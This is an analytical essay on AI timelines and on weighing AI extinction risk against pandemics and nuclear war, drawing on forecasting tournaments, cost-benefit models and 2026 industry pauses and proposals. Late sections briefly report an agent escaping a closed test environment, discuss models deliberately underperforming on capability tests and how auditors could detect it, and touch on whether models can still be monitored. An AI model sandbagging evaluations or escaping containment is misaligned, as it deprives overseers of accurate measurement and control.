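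Which timeline the next researcher should prepare for also depends on what other researchers are doing. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few people were preparing for early arrival. Ord now worries that specialists may focus on it too much, while Levin is not sure that their current division of effort is far wrong. Delaney suggests finding out how much of the field's effort goes towards each timeline. Such a study would be cheap and could supply the values of h that Cotton-Barratt had to take from five colleagues.

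## Weighing AI against pandemics, nuclear war and other extinction risks

A government or charity that wants to protect humanity has to decide which dangers to prioritize as well as which dates to plan for. A forecast of when strong AI will arrive affects the choice of dangers, because strong AI cannot harm anyone until it exists, whereas viruses and nuclear weapons already exist.

For each danger, the value of a little more effort is:

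chance that the danger arises in the period × chance that it then causes extinction × share of that risk the effort removes

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arising in the next ten years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk of extinction is then 1%. If an extra $100 million removed a thousandth of that risk, it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today.

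A timeline gives the chance that the danger arises, so doubling the chance of early AI doubles the value of work on it if nothing else changes. Early arrival may also make the danger more likely to lead to extinction, because it leaves less time for safeguards, and it can increase how much each person's work reduces the risk.

### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

The best-known estimates, in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, cover existential catastrophe, not only extinction, over the following hundred years. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar gives the AI results beside Ord's figures, and Williams covers the pandemic results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

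| | Ord, by 2120 | Experts, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | No estimate | No separate estimate |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The expert figures are medians among specialists in each subject. Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, so their 1% could easily have been quite different. Superforecasters gave 0.0043% for all causes that do not start with people, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) reports Metaculus users' forecasts of near-extinction by 2100, which round to 0.00% for climate change and 3.39% for AI.

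All these groups rank AI as the largest risk, but they disagree about how large it is and what comes second. Ord and the experts consider engineered pandemics more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The experts' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI, and a hundred times as high for engineered pandemics.

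Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly narrowed these gaps, although participants could earn money by persuading each other. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so many of the experts probably took extinction seriously before they signed up. The superforecasters had qualified through their forecasts on questions about the next two years or less, which may be weak evidence of how well they can judge the next eighty.

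People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a survey of the public, discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by the wording, but such a large effect is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 0.01% and 0.07%.

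### How much of the disagreement is about timing?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on four tests of AI, giving the actual results average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% respectively.

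This casts doubt on any low estimate of AI risk that depends on AI arriving late. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about the long run than anyone else.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement is about what AI would do once it existed rather than when it would arrive.

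Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and people would fight back. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, might need to succeed only once, and could make the earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal. Faster progress in AI does not resolve this disagreement, but it makes resolving it more urgent.

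Newer forecasts also show that the comparison depends strongly on the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In its "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in its "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then.

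| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. That leaves roughly 5% for all other causes in either case, though subtracting medians is imprecise. The experts seem to think the pace of AI progress mainly affects the risk from AI and leaves the other risks about the same.

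### AI against engineered pandemics

A full comparison needs a figure for every part of the calculation. This example covers the next ten years and an extra $100 million for either problem.

The biorisk experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance that one would cause extinction. Spread evenly over the years, the 3% is about a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe per decade, and one in three of those catastrophes would cause extinction. For AI, the experts' 6% will serve as the chance of extinction if strong AI arrives, even if extinction comes some years later.

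Nobody has measured how much $100 million would reduce the risk from pandemics or AI. Suppose it would remove 0.5% of the pandemic risk and 0.1% of the AI risk. The pandemic figure is higher because specialists already know several useful things to buy, such as better masks, early detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what would keep a superintelligence under control.

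| | Chance it arises in ten years | Chance of extinction if it does | Share removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.4% | 33% | 0.5% | 53,000 |
| AI, if early arrival is unlikely | 2% | 6% | 0.1% | 9,600 |
| AI, if early arrival is quite possible | 20% | 6% | 0.1% | 96,000 |
| AI, if early arrival is probable | 60% | 6% | 0.1% | 288,000 |

Pandemic work saves more than five times as many lives as AI work if the chance is 2%, but AI work saves nearly twice as many if the chance is 20%. AI work overtakes pandemic work at about 11%, and its lead grows as the probability rises. Two people who put the chance at 20% and 60% may therefore disagree about timelines and still agree on where the next $100 million should go.

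The assumption about what the money achieves matters just as much. This table changes only how much larger a share of its own risk pandemic work removes than AI work does.

| Pandemic work removes | AI at 2% | AI at 20% | AI at 60% | Ranking changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same share | About equal | AI first | AI first | 2% |
| 5 times the share | Pandemics first | AI first | AI first | 11% |
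| 10 times the share | Pandemics first | About equal | AI first | 22% |
| 30 times the share | Pandemics first | Pandemics first | Pandemics first | 67% |

The cautious estimate for the next ten years was 30%. At that probability, pandemic work would have to be more than thirteen times as effective as AI work to be the higher priority. This is possible, since a cheap, proven measure can easily be thirteen times as effective as a vague research project, but it would have to be true of the particular projects that need money.

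Superforecasters thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity had only about a one in eighty chance of killing everyone. On their figures, the extinction risk from such a pandemic is so small that AI comes first even at 2%, and even if pandemic work removes five times as large a share of its risk as AI work does. People who think both risks are tiny can still prioritise AI over pandemics by a wide margin.

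This ranking applies to the next $100 million, not the whole budget, because returns diminish. If the share of AI risk that each addition removes is inversely proportional to total effort, AI loses its lead when effort on it reaches about 1.8 times today's level in the 20% case and about 5.4 times in the 60% case.

### Which danger comes first

Suppose other dangers together have a constant 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Over 75 years, the chance that one of them does so is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%. Over five years it is 0.5%, so if strong AI comes in five years, they are unlikely to cause extinction first.

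This changes AI's own priority only slightly. Cotton-Barratt's general formula, which compares work on any two existential risks, weights each risk by the chance that humanity will survive long enough to face it. AI that was certain to arrive in 75 years would therefore keep 93% of its weight, and AI certain to arrive in five would keep 99.5%.

The effect on other priorities can be larger. If AI kills everyone, earlier work on pandemics will have had no lasting benefit. If AI goes well, it may design vaccines and detect outbreaks so quickly that no pandemic could threaten humanity again. Suppose strong AI arrives in year five, with a 10% chance of causing extinction, a 50% chance of removing the other dangers and a 40% chance of leaving them unchanged. The chance that another danger destroys humanity within 75 years then falls from about 7% to 3%.

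If strong AI arrives in five years, slow projects lose most of their value. A stockpile of masks that is ready in two years can still protect people for the remaining three, but a twenty-year programme to redesign ventilation in public buildings would still be in its early stages.

Forethought uses "state risk" to mean danger that builds up for as long as the world remains in a hazardous condition. Taken alone, state risk is a reason to reach superintelligence quickly. But if that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting another ten years adds only about one percentage point of risk from causes other than AI. If those years lowered the chance of extinction from AI from 10% to 8%, the delay would be well worth it.

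### How AI could change the other risks

Assuming a constant yearly rate may be badly wrong, because AI could increase other dangers before it reduces them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

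*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for attacks by one person. It considers AI that helps another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

With increases like these, a short wait can be more dangerous than a long one. If the chance of a large epidemic caused by people is 1.5% a year, the total chance over five years is about 7%. At 0.3% a year, it is about 6% over twenty years.

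They could also change the comparison between AI and pandemics. If AI made extinction-level pandemics five times as likely too, the pandemic work in the earlier table would save about 267,000 lives instead of 53,000. That is well ahead of AI work at a 20% chance of early arrival, and AI work would not overtake it until that chance reached 56%. The true increase may be less than fivefold, because the forecasts concern much smaller epidemics, and a virus that can kill everyone is harder to make than one that can kill 100,000 people. Still, if fast progress is a reason to raise the AI figure, it may also be a reason to raise the pandemic figure.

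Safeguards could undo much of the increase. The same experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

The risk of war could change in a similar way. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence first might attack while it could still resist. Forethought suggests that this danger may end once one country has a decisive advantage, or once several countries use AI to agree on a stable division of power. But if strong AI spread to many countries without such an agreement, it could give all of them new weapons and leave them just as suspicious of each other, so the risk might remain high or increase.

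These connections make it easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose the risk of extinction is 3% from AI and 1% from engineered pandemics, and both figures include the same 0.5% chance that an AI causes extinction by designing and releasing a virus. The combined risk is 3.5%, not 4%. Williams suggests that biorisk experts may have had such cases in mind, because their overall estimates were higher than their forecasts for laboratory leaks and biological weapons seemed to justify.

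It does not matter much which heading the shared half-point goes under, provided it is counted only once. When judging projects, however, an analyst can count too little. Checking orders for synthetic DNA would hinder a terrorist, a terrorist with an AI and an AI acting alone, so an analyst who credited it only with stopping the terrorist would undervalue it.

### Thorstad's doubts about the value of survival

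Some people give preventing extinction priority over everything else because extinction would rule out all future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the belief that the risk is high. If humanity faces great danger in every century, surviving this one gives us much less extra time than we might think.

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the simple model behind this argument. The simple model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same probability of ending in extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that equals the value of five centuries.

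Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, removing 1% of this century's extinction risk is worth 1% of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century, which is an enormous amount of human life but not the trillions of lives that some people have in mind. Pessimists should value a cut of one percentage point less than optimists do, because it gains a century when the risk is 1% but only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%.

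A common reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous "time of perils", and that the risk will fall sharply if we get through it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Survival is then worth a thousand centuries, and removing 1% of this century's risk, which lowers it from 20% to 19.8%, is worth two centuries, two hundred times as much as before. But this reply has to explain why the risk would stay so low for so long, and the usual explanation is that well-behaved superintelligence will keep us safe. Someone who doubts this has good reason to accept Thorstad's conclusion.

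The argument does little to change the ranking of AI and pandemics. Preventing extinction from either one preserves nearly the same future, so the value of that future raises the importance of both by about the same factor. The small difference is that people saved from a pandemic before strong AI arrives must still survive its arrival. If AI has a 10% chance of killing them, the future that pandemic work preserves is worth about 10% less.

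How long a safeguard lasts can matter more. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government repeals after five years. The law could be decisive if strong AI would otherwise arrive in year four, but it might achieve nothing if strong AI were twenty years away. A shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years, but the danger it removes is very small.

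### What the present generation might pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the sort governments use for road safety, already supports spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even without counting future generations. They think this is a better basis for policy in a democracy, because an argument from all future lives would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

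In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) bases his estimate on the value American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the pandemic in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people.

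In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. His main case assumes a 1% risk if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

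| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of output. In about 65% of runs it was best to spend at least 1%, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

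ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger, and W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of output. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and Jones's model would recommend spending nothing.

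The answer therefore depends heavily on which forecasters we believe. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, or about 0.4% per decade. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is then nearly 6% of output. Superforecasters gave a 0.03% chance by 2050, and on the same assumptions the best level is zero. Both forecasts already allow for the safety work the forecasters expected, so the risk without that work would be somewhat higher.

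The zero also depends on a pessimistic assumption about small budgets. In Jones's main case, the first $100 million removes only about a millionth of the total risk, whereas the comparison with pandemics used a thousandth. A few talented researchers or a well-designed test could plausibly remove far more than a millionth, and would then be worth paying for even if the risk is low. Jones gives good reason to think that large budgets could be justified, but he has no evidence of how much they would reduce the risk.

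### What funders have chosen

Spending on extinction risks is hard to total because much of it has another main purpose. Hospitals built for ordinary illness would help in an engineered pandemic, and AI companies make their models more obedient partly because customers want that. The amounts that can be identified bear little relation to the estimated risks. Ord reported in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. NASA spent about $325 million on a single mission to change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it in 2022. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are about 33,000 times as likely as asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe.

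The asteroid mission was not a waste, since it tested a method that may work for centuries. Governments also spend far more on defence against disease than on the treaty alone. But a funder looking for neglected problems should expect to find them among the dangers that have no dedicated agency.

Participants in the 2022 tournament said how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 more researchers among the risks, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They also divided a hypothetical $50 billion, assuming that nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophes. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most of this money to nuclear risk, with AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less than nuclear risk in total but was underfunded at present.

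The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a larger change. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025) that its new work would focus on helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence, though its existing advice on other subjects would remain available. It thought that leading companies could plausibly build such AI by 2030, that the risks were serious and that people had done fairly little to reduce them. This reasoning doesn't require arrival by 2030 to be likely. An organisation that advises individuals can specialise more safely than a government, because other charities can cover the subjects it leaves.

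Large donors have moved in different directions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has programmes for both AI and biosecurity, so it can expand its work on AI without giving up work on pandemics. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the main private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. When a donor of that size leaves a small field, each additional dollar may achieve more than before, because it can fund better projects that the donor would otherwise have supported.

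### Why pandemics and nuclear war still need money

Even a funder who ranks AI first has reasons to keep paying for other work. A pandemic or war that killed a billion people would be terrible in itself, and Forethought argues that the survivors might also be less democratic and less willing to cooperate when superintelligence arrived. Some of the work also reduces risks from AI directly, as the forecasts about DNA checks show. Finally, expertise is slow to rebuild, so if arms control specialists leave for other careers, a government can't replace them when a crisis starts.

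Nuclear war looks more important when we count catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Superforecasters gave it a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 2.13% for AI, although they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of eight billion people, their forecasts would imply about 44 million expected deaths by 2100 from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If such catastrophes killed a fifth of humanity instead, the expected deaths would be about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear war.

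The case for prioritising AI is stronger if we use the experts' figures, or if we adjust the superforecasters' figures for how much they have underestimated AI progress. A funder who cares mainly about future generations would also put AI ahead. But a government whose first duty is to people alive today could agree that AI poses a serious risk and still spend as much on preventing nuclear war as on reducing that risk.

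## Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

Informed people put the chance that strong AI arrives by the end of 2029 at between about 10% and 50%, and METR's report moved some forecasts by years. Governments and funders can't wait for everyone to agree, but for many of their decisions the right choice is the same at 10% as at 50%.

### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose preparing for early arrival costs C whatever happens, and saves B only if strong AI does arrive early. If the chance of early arrival is p, preparing is worth pB − C on average. It is therefore worth doing when:

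p > C/B

With C = 1 and B = 20, the threshold for preparing is 5%. Preparing gains 1 unit on average if the forecast is 10%, and 9 units if it is 50%, so two officials with those forecasts should both prepare. If C were 6, the threshold would be 30%, and only the one with the 50% forecast should prepare. It makes sense to work out the threshold first, and to argue about the forecast only if people's estimates fall on both sides of it.

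The benefit of preparation is often harder to estimate than the probability. If preparation would save only 5 units, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. An official may therefore hesitate because the safeguards seem weak, even if AI seems near.

Some early work still helps if strong AI comes late. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, will be useful in 2040 too. Call the value of this help H. Preparing early can also do harm if strong AI comes late, because people who raised the alarm may lose credibility. Call that loss F. The threshold becomes:

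p > (C − H + F)/(B − H + F)

| With C = 1 and B = 20 | H | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work is useless if AI comes late | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Half its cost comes back | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6% |
| It pays for itself | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A false alarm costs as much as the work | 0 | 1 | 9.5% |
| A false alarm costs twice as much | 0 | 2 | 13.6% |
| Half the cost comes back, and a false alarm costs as much as the work | 0.5 | 1 | 7.3% |

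A false alarm could easily lead to an expected loss of 2 units. It would do so if it created a 10% chance that officials would ignore a later, correct warning, and ignoring that warning would lose the full 20 units. The threshold would then be 13.6%, so someone who gives early arrival a 10% chance should no longer prepare in this way. Hanson's worry about scaremongering can therefore change a decision, at least for people with cautious forecasts.

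Cotton-Barratt shared some of this worry. If work on early arrival grew too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly if AI didn't arrive on schedule, and people might then pay less attention to the more likely case in which AI arrives late. But he thought it should be possible to guard against this. One way is to state a probability instead of predicting that AI will arrive by a certain date. A team that gives a 10% chance of strong AI by 2029 has not embarrassed itself if it hasn't arrived by 2030. Much preparation, such as drafting an emergency plan, can also be done without alarming the public.

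The rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but an official could also wait a year and then decide. Suppose waiting halves the benefit of preparing, and the year's evidence shows for certain whether strong AI will arrive early. Waiting is then worth p × (10 − 1) and preparing now is worth 20p − 1, so preparing now is better if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Being able to wait therefore raises the threshold from 5% to about 9%, or by less if the evidence is unclear.

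According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, a year of new data ought to narrow the forecast for automated coding but "could easily" widen it. If progress looks slow, the probability spreads over many more years, and the forecasters may end up less sure of the date than before.

### Mistakes people make with forecasts

A median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, so someone who plans to finish preparing on that date has an even chance of being late. In June 2025 Eli Lifland's median for AGI was roughly 2032, but he also gave it a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027, according to quotations collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A plan based only on "2032" leaves out that chance of early arrival, which is at least three times the 5% threshold. People can make the same mistake by reading only a headline. Lifland and colleagues called their November forecast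 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Another mistake is to conclude that preparation need not start because something will probably not happen soon. Fermi did this in 1939, when he dismissed the chain reaction as a remote possibility despite giving it a chance of about 10%. People making this mistake often argue that an event is unlikely without mentioning what preparation would take. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early arrival only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, which still implies an 18% chance of early arrival if one of the two was certain to happen.

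Cotton-Barratt also explained why people might avoid such work even when it was worth doing. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 1%. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back with better understanding and decide that the true chance was far lower, perhaps effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a project that will very likely look like a waste of time afterwards. He noted an opposite bias towards problems that are close and concrete, but on balance he thought the fear of looking silly was stronger.

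If early arrival has a 10% chance, a correct decision to prepare for it will look like a waste nine times out of ten. Funders can protect their staff from being blamed for such decisions by recording the forecast, the cost and the expected benefit at the time, and later judging the decision by that record.

People also mix up milestones, and the word "superintelligence" makes this easy. Mowshowitz uses it both for AI that can automate AI research and for AI that can do all digital work. Tadepalli, who insists that evidence about the first is not evidence about the second, sums up the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". These shortcuts are reasonable in a blog post, but a planner who applied the SAR forecast of "likely in 2027" to TED-AI would overstate what the forecasters believed. Planners can catch this mistake by checking that each probability in a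 plan is for the same milestone as in its source.

Some people revise their forecasts in only one direction. Tadepalli calls recent changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric". Some readers said METR's report made them feel physically ill, while OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's return to the front, which he thinks point the other way, make a much less exciting story. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they decide, each time AI passes a test, that the test was too easy.

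If your estimate is 30% and you think the next report has an even chance of raising it to 45%, you should expect an equal chance of it falling to 15%. If you expect it to rise either way, your estimate is already too low. Several revisions in the same direction do not prove bias, though, since someone who starts far from the truth may need that many to reach it. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029, and in 2026 he moved it to an earlier date, so he at least has followed the evidence both ways.

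The last mistake is to choose a plan that works for only one arrival date. A field that had strictly followed Ord's 2014 advice to recruit first and leave most direct research until later would now have plenty of people but few results, with perhaps three years left. A charity that spent its whole endowment by the end of 2028 would have nothing left to spend in the 2030s if strong AI came in 2040. Planners can test for this mistake by asking what they would have ready in eighteen months and what they could still do in fifteen years.

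### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Cotton-Barratt recommended a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, instead of a single strategy for both. According to Delaney, work on AI companies' internal policies can matter even if very little time is left, and US government policy matters on almost any timeline. In Delaney's view, building up the field produces benefits later, as does policy work in China and in middle-sized powers. One reader of Delaney's essay suggested drawing a grid of projects against arrival dates to find any project that scores well for every date.

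A hypothetical fund spends $100 million a year on extinction risks. It puts $25 million into AI work that will be ready by 2029, $20 million into slower AI projects and $35 million into work on pandemics and nuclear war. It keeps the remaining $20 million in reserve.

The fund reviews this division every three months, on fixed dates. If research is moving at twice its old speed, three months brings as much progress as six months used to, so an annual review would be too slow. At each review, the trustees write down their probabilities and the best evidence against those estimates, then decide even if the evidence is unclear. Between reviews, they ignore headlines unless an agreed trigger occurs.

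The table gives some possible triggers. The amounts are illustrative, but each row names something that outsiders could check.

| Observation | Effect on AI's share | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find a second company improving its models at 1.7 times its old rate or faster | Up | Moves $5 million from the reserve to AI work for early arrival |
| Outside assessors confirm that a company has a SAR | Up | Moves the whole reserve to AI work that can finish within a year |
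| A new assessment of Anthropic gives 1.3 times or less | Down | Moves $5 million from AI to pandemics and nuclear war |
| No company is close to a SAR by the end of 2028 | Down | Takes $10 million from AI work for early arrival, half for slower AI projects and half for other dangers |
| Other donors double their spending on AI safety and the forecast stays the same | Down | Moves $10 million from AI to pandemics |
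| A controlled trial shows that AI enables untrained people to make a dangerous virus | Down | Moves $10 million from AI to pandemics |
| Leading countries agree on limits to AI research and can verify them | Unchanged | Moves $10 million from emergency AI work to slower AI projects |

The fund leaves a gap between 1.3 and 1.7 because estimates like METR's are so imprecise. With a single threshold, small measurement errors could send money back and forth every quarter. The gap means the evidence has to change a lot before the fund reverses a decision.

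Companies might also try to influence the measurements. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a company could make its models deliberately underperform on tests of research ability. According to the paper, auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on research tasks and checking the company's records for evidence of it. The fund should therefore give less weight to scores that companies report for their own models.

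### Buying time

If safeguards won't be ready, the alternative to working faster is to delay strong AI. Anthropic has recently put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if needed.

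Anthropic has held up one training run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, each day the run is held up postpones those capabilities by only about an hour and a half.

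That is a fair measure of the delay as a way to gain time, but Anthropic may gain more from what it does with the six weeks. If better security prevents a theft, the delay will have been well worth it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned the announcement, wondering whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the pause as cover.

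Anthropic also promised an experiment that could gain more time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both waits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar calculation for superintelligence.

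| Waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because each new model has to wait. Researchers limit the delay by continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree quite well, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so any fault in it would affect both. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had earlier spoken of gaining "even an extra year or two", which none of these waits would provide.

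### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed that all leading companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

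OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It says this came "at a real competitive cost", which gave it a practical reason to want other companies to slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

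A comment on StanislavKrym's post shows how this can happen even among companies that care about safety. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if that company leads the race, and a 60% chance if another does. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. If every company believes this about itself, none will stop, even if they all think a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%.

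An agreement could solve this problem, but OpenAI's proposal lacks details it would need to work. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal also relies on perplexity, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

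*How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a numerical limit. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government might cap it at about 1% a month. This is less strict than it sounds, because three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 40% in seventeen months. The paper itself calls such a threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

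The AI Futures Project no longer thinks that limits like these, which depend on judging whether safeguards are good enough, are the right way to slow development at present. Lifland prefers to cap how much computing power companies may use for AI research, an amount that inspectors can measure.

### Should effort go into delay or preparation?

Suppose strong AI will arrive in three years and safeguards will take four years to prepare. Delaying strong AI by a year or cutting preparation time by a quarter would close the gap. A 60-day waiting period would close about a third of the gap if it delayed strong AI by as much as Gould and Bostock estimate it would delay superintelligence. Anthropic's six-week delay would close less than 1% of the gap.

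Delay helps every safeguard at once, including treaties and training programmes that money can't speed up much. Lifland thinks that, even with AI helping, we are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, so preparation alone will not be enough. His group wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would postpone superintelligence to 2040. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further than Amodei for a similar reason. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than drive a little slower.

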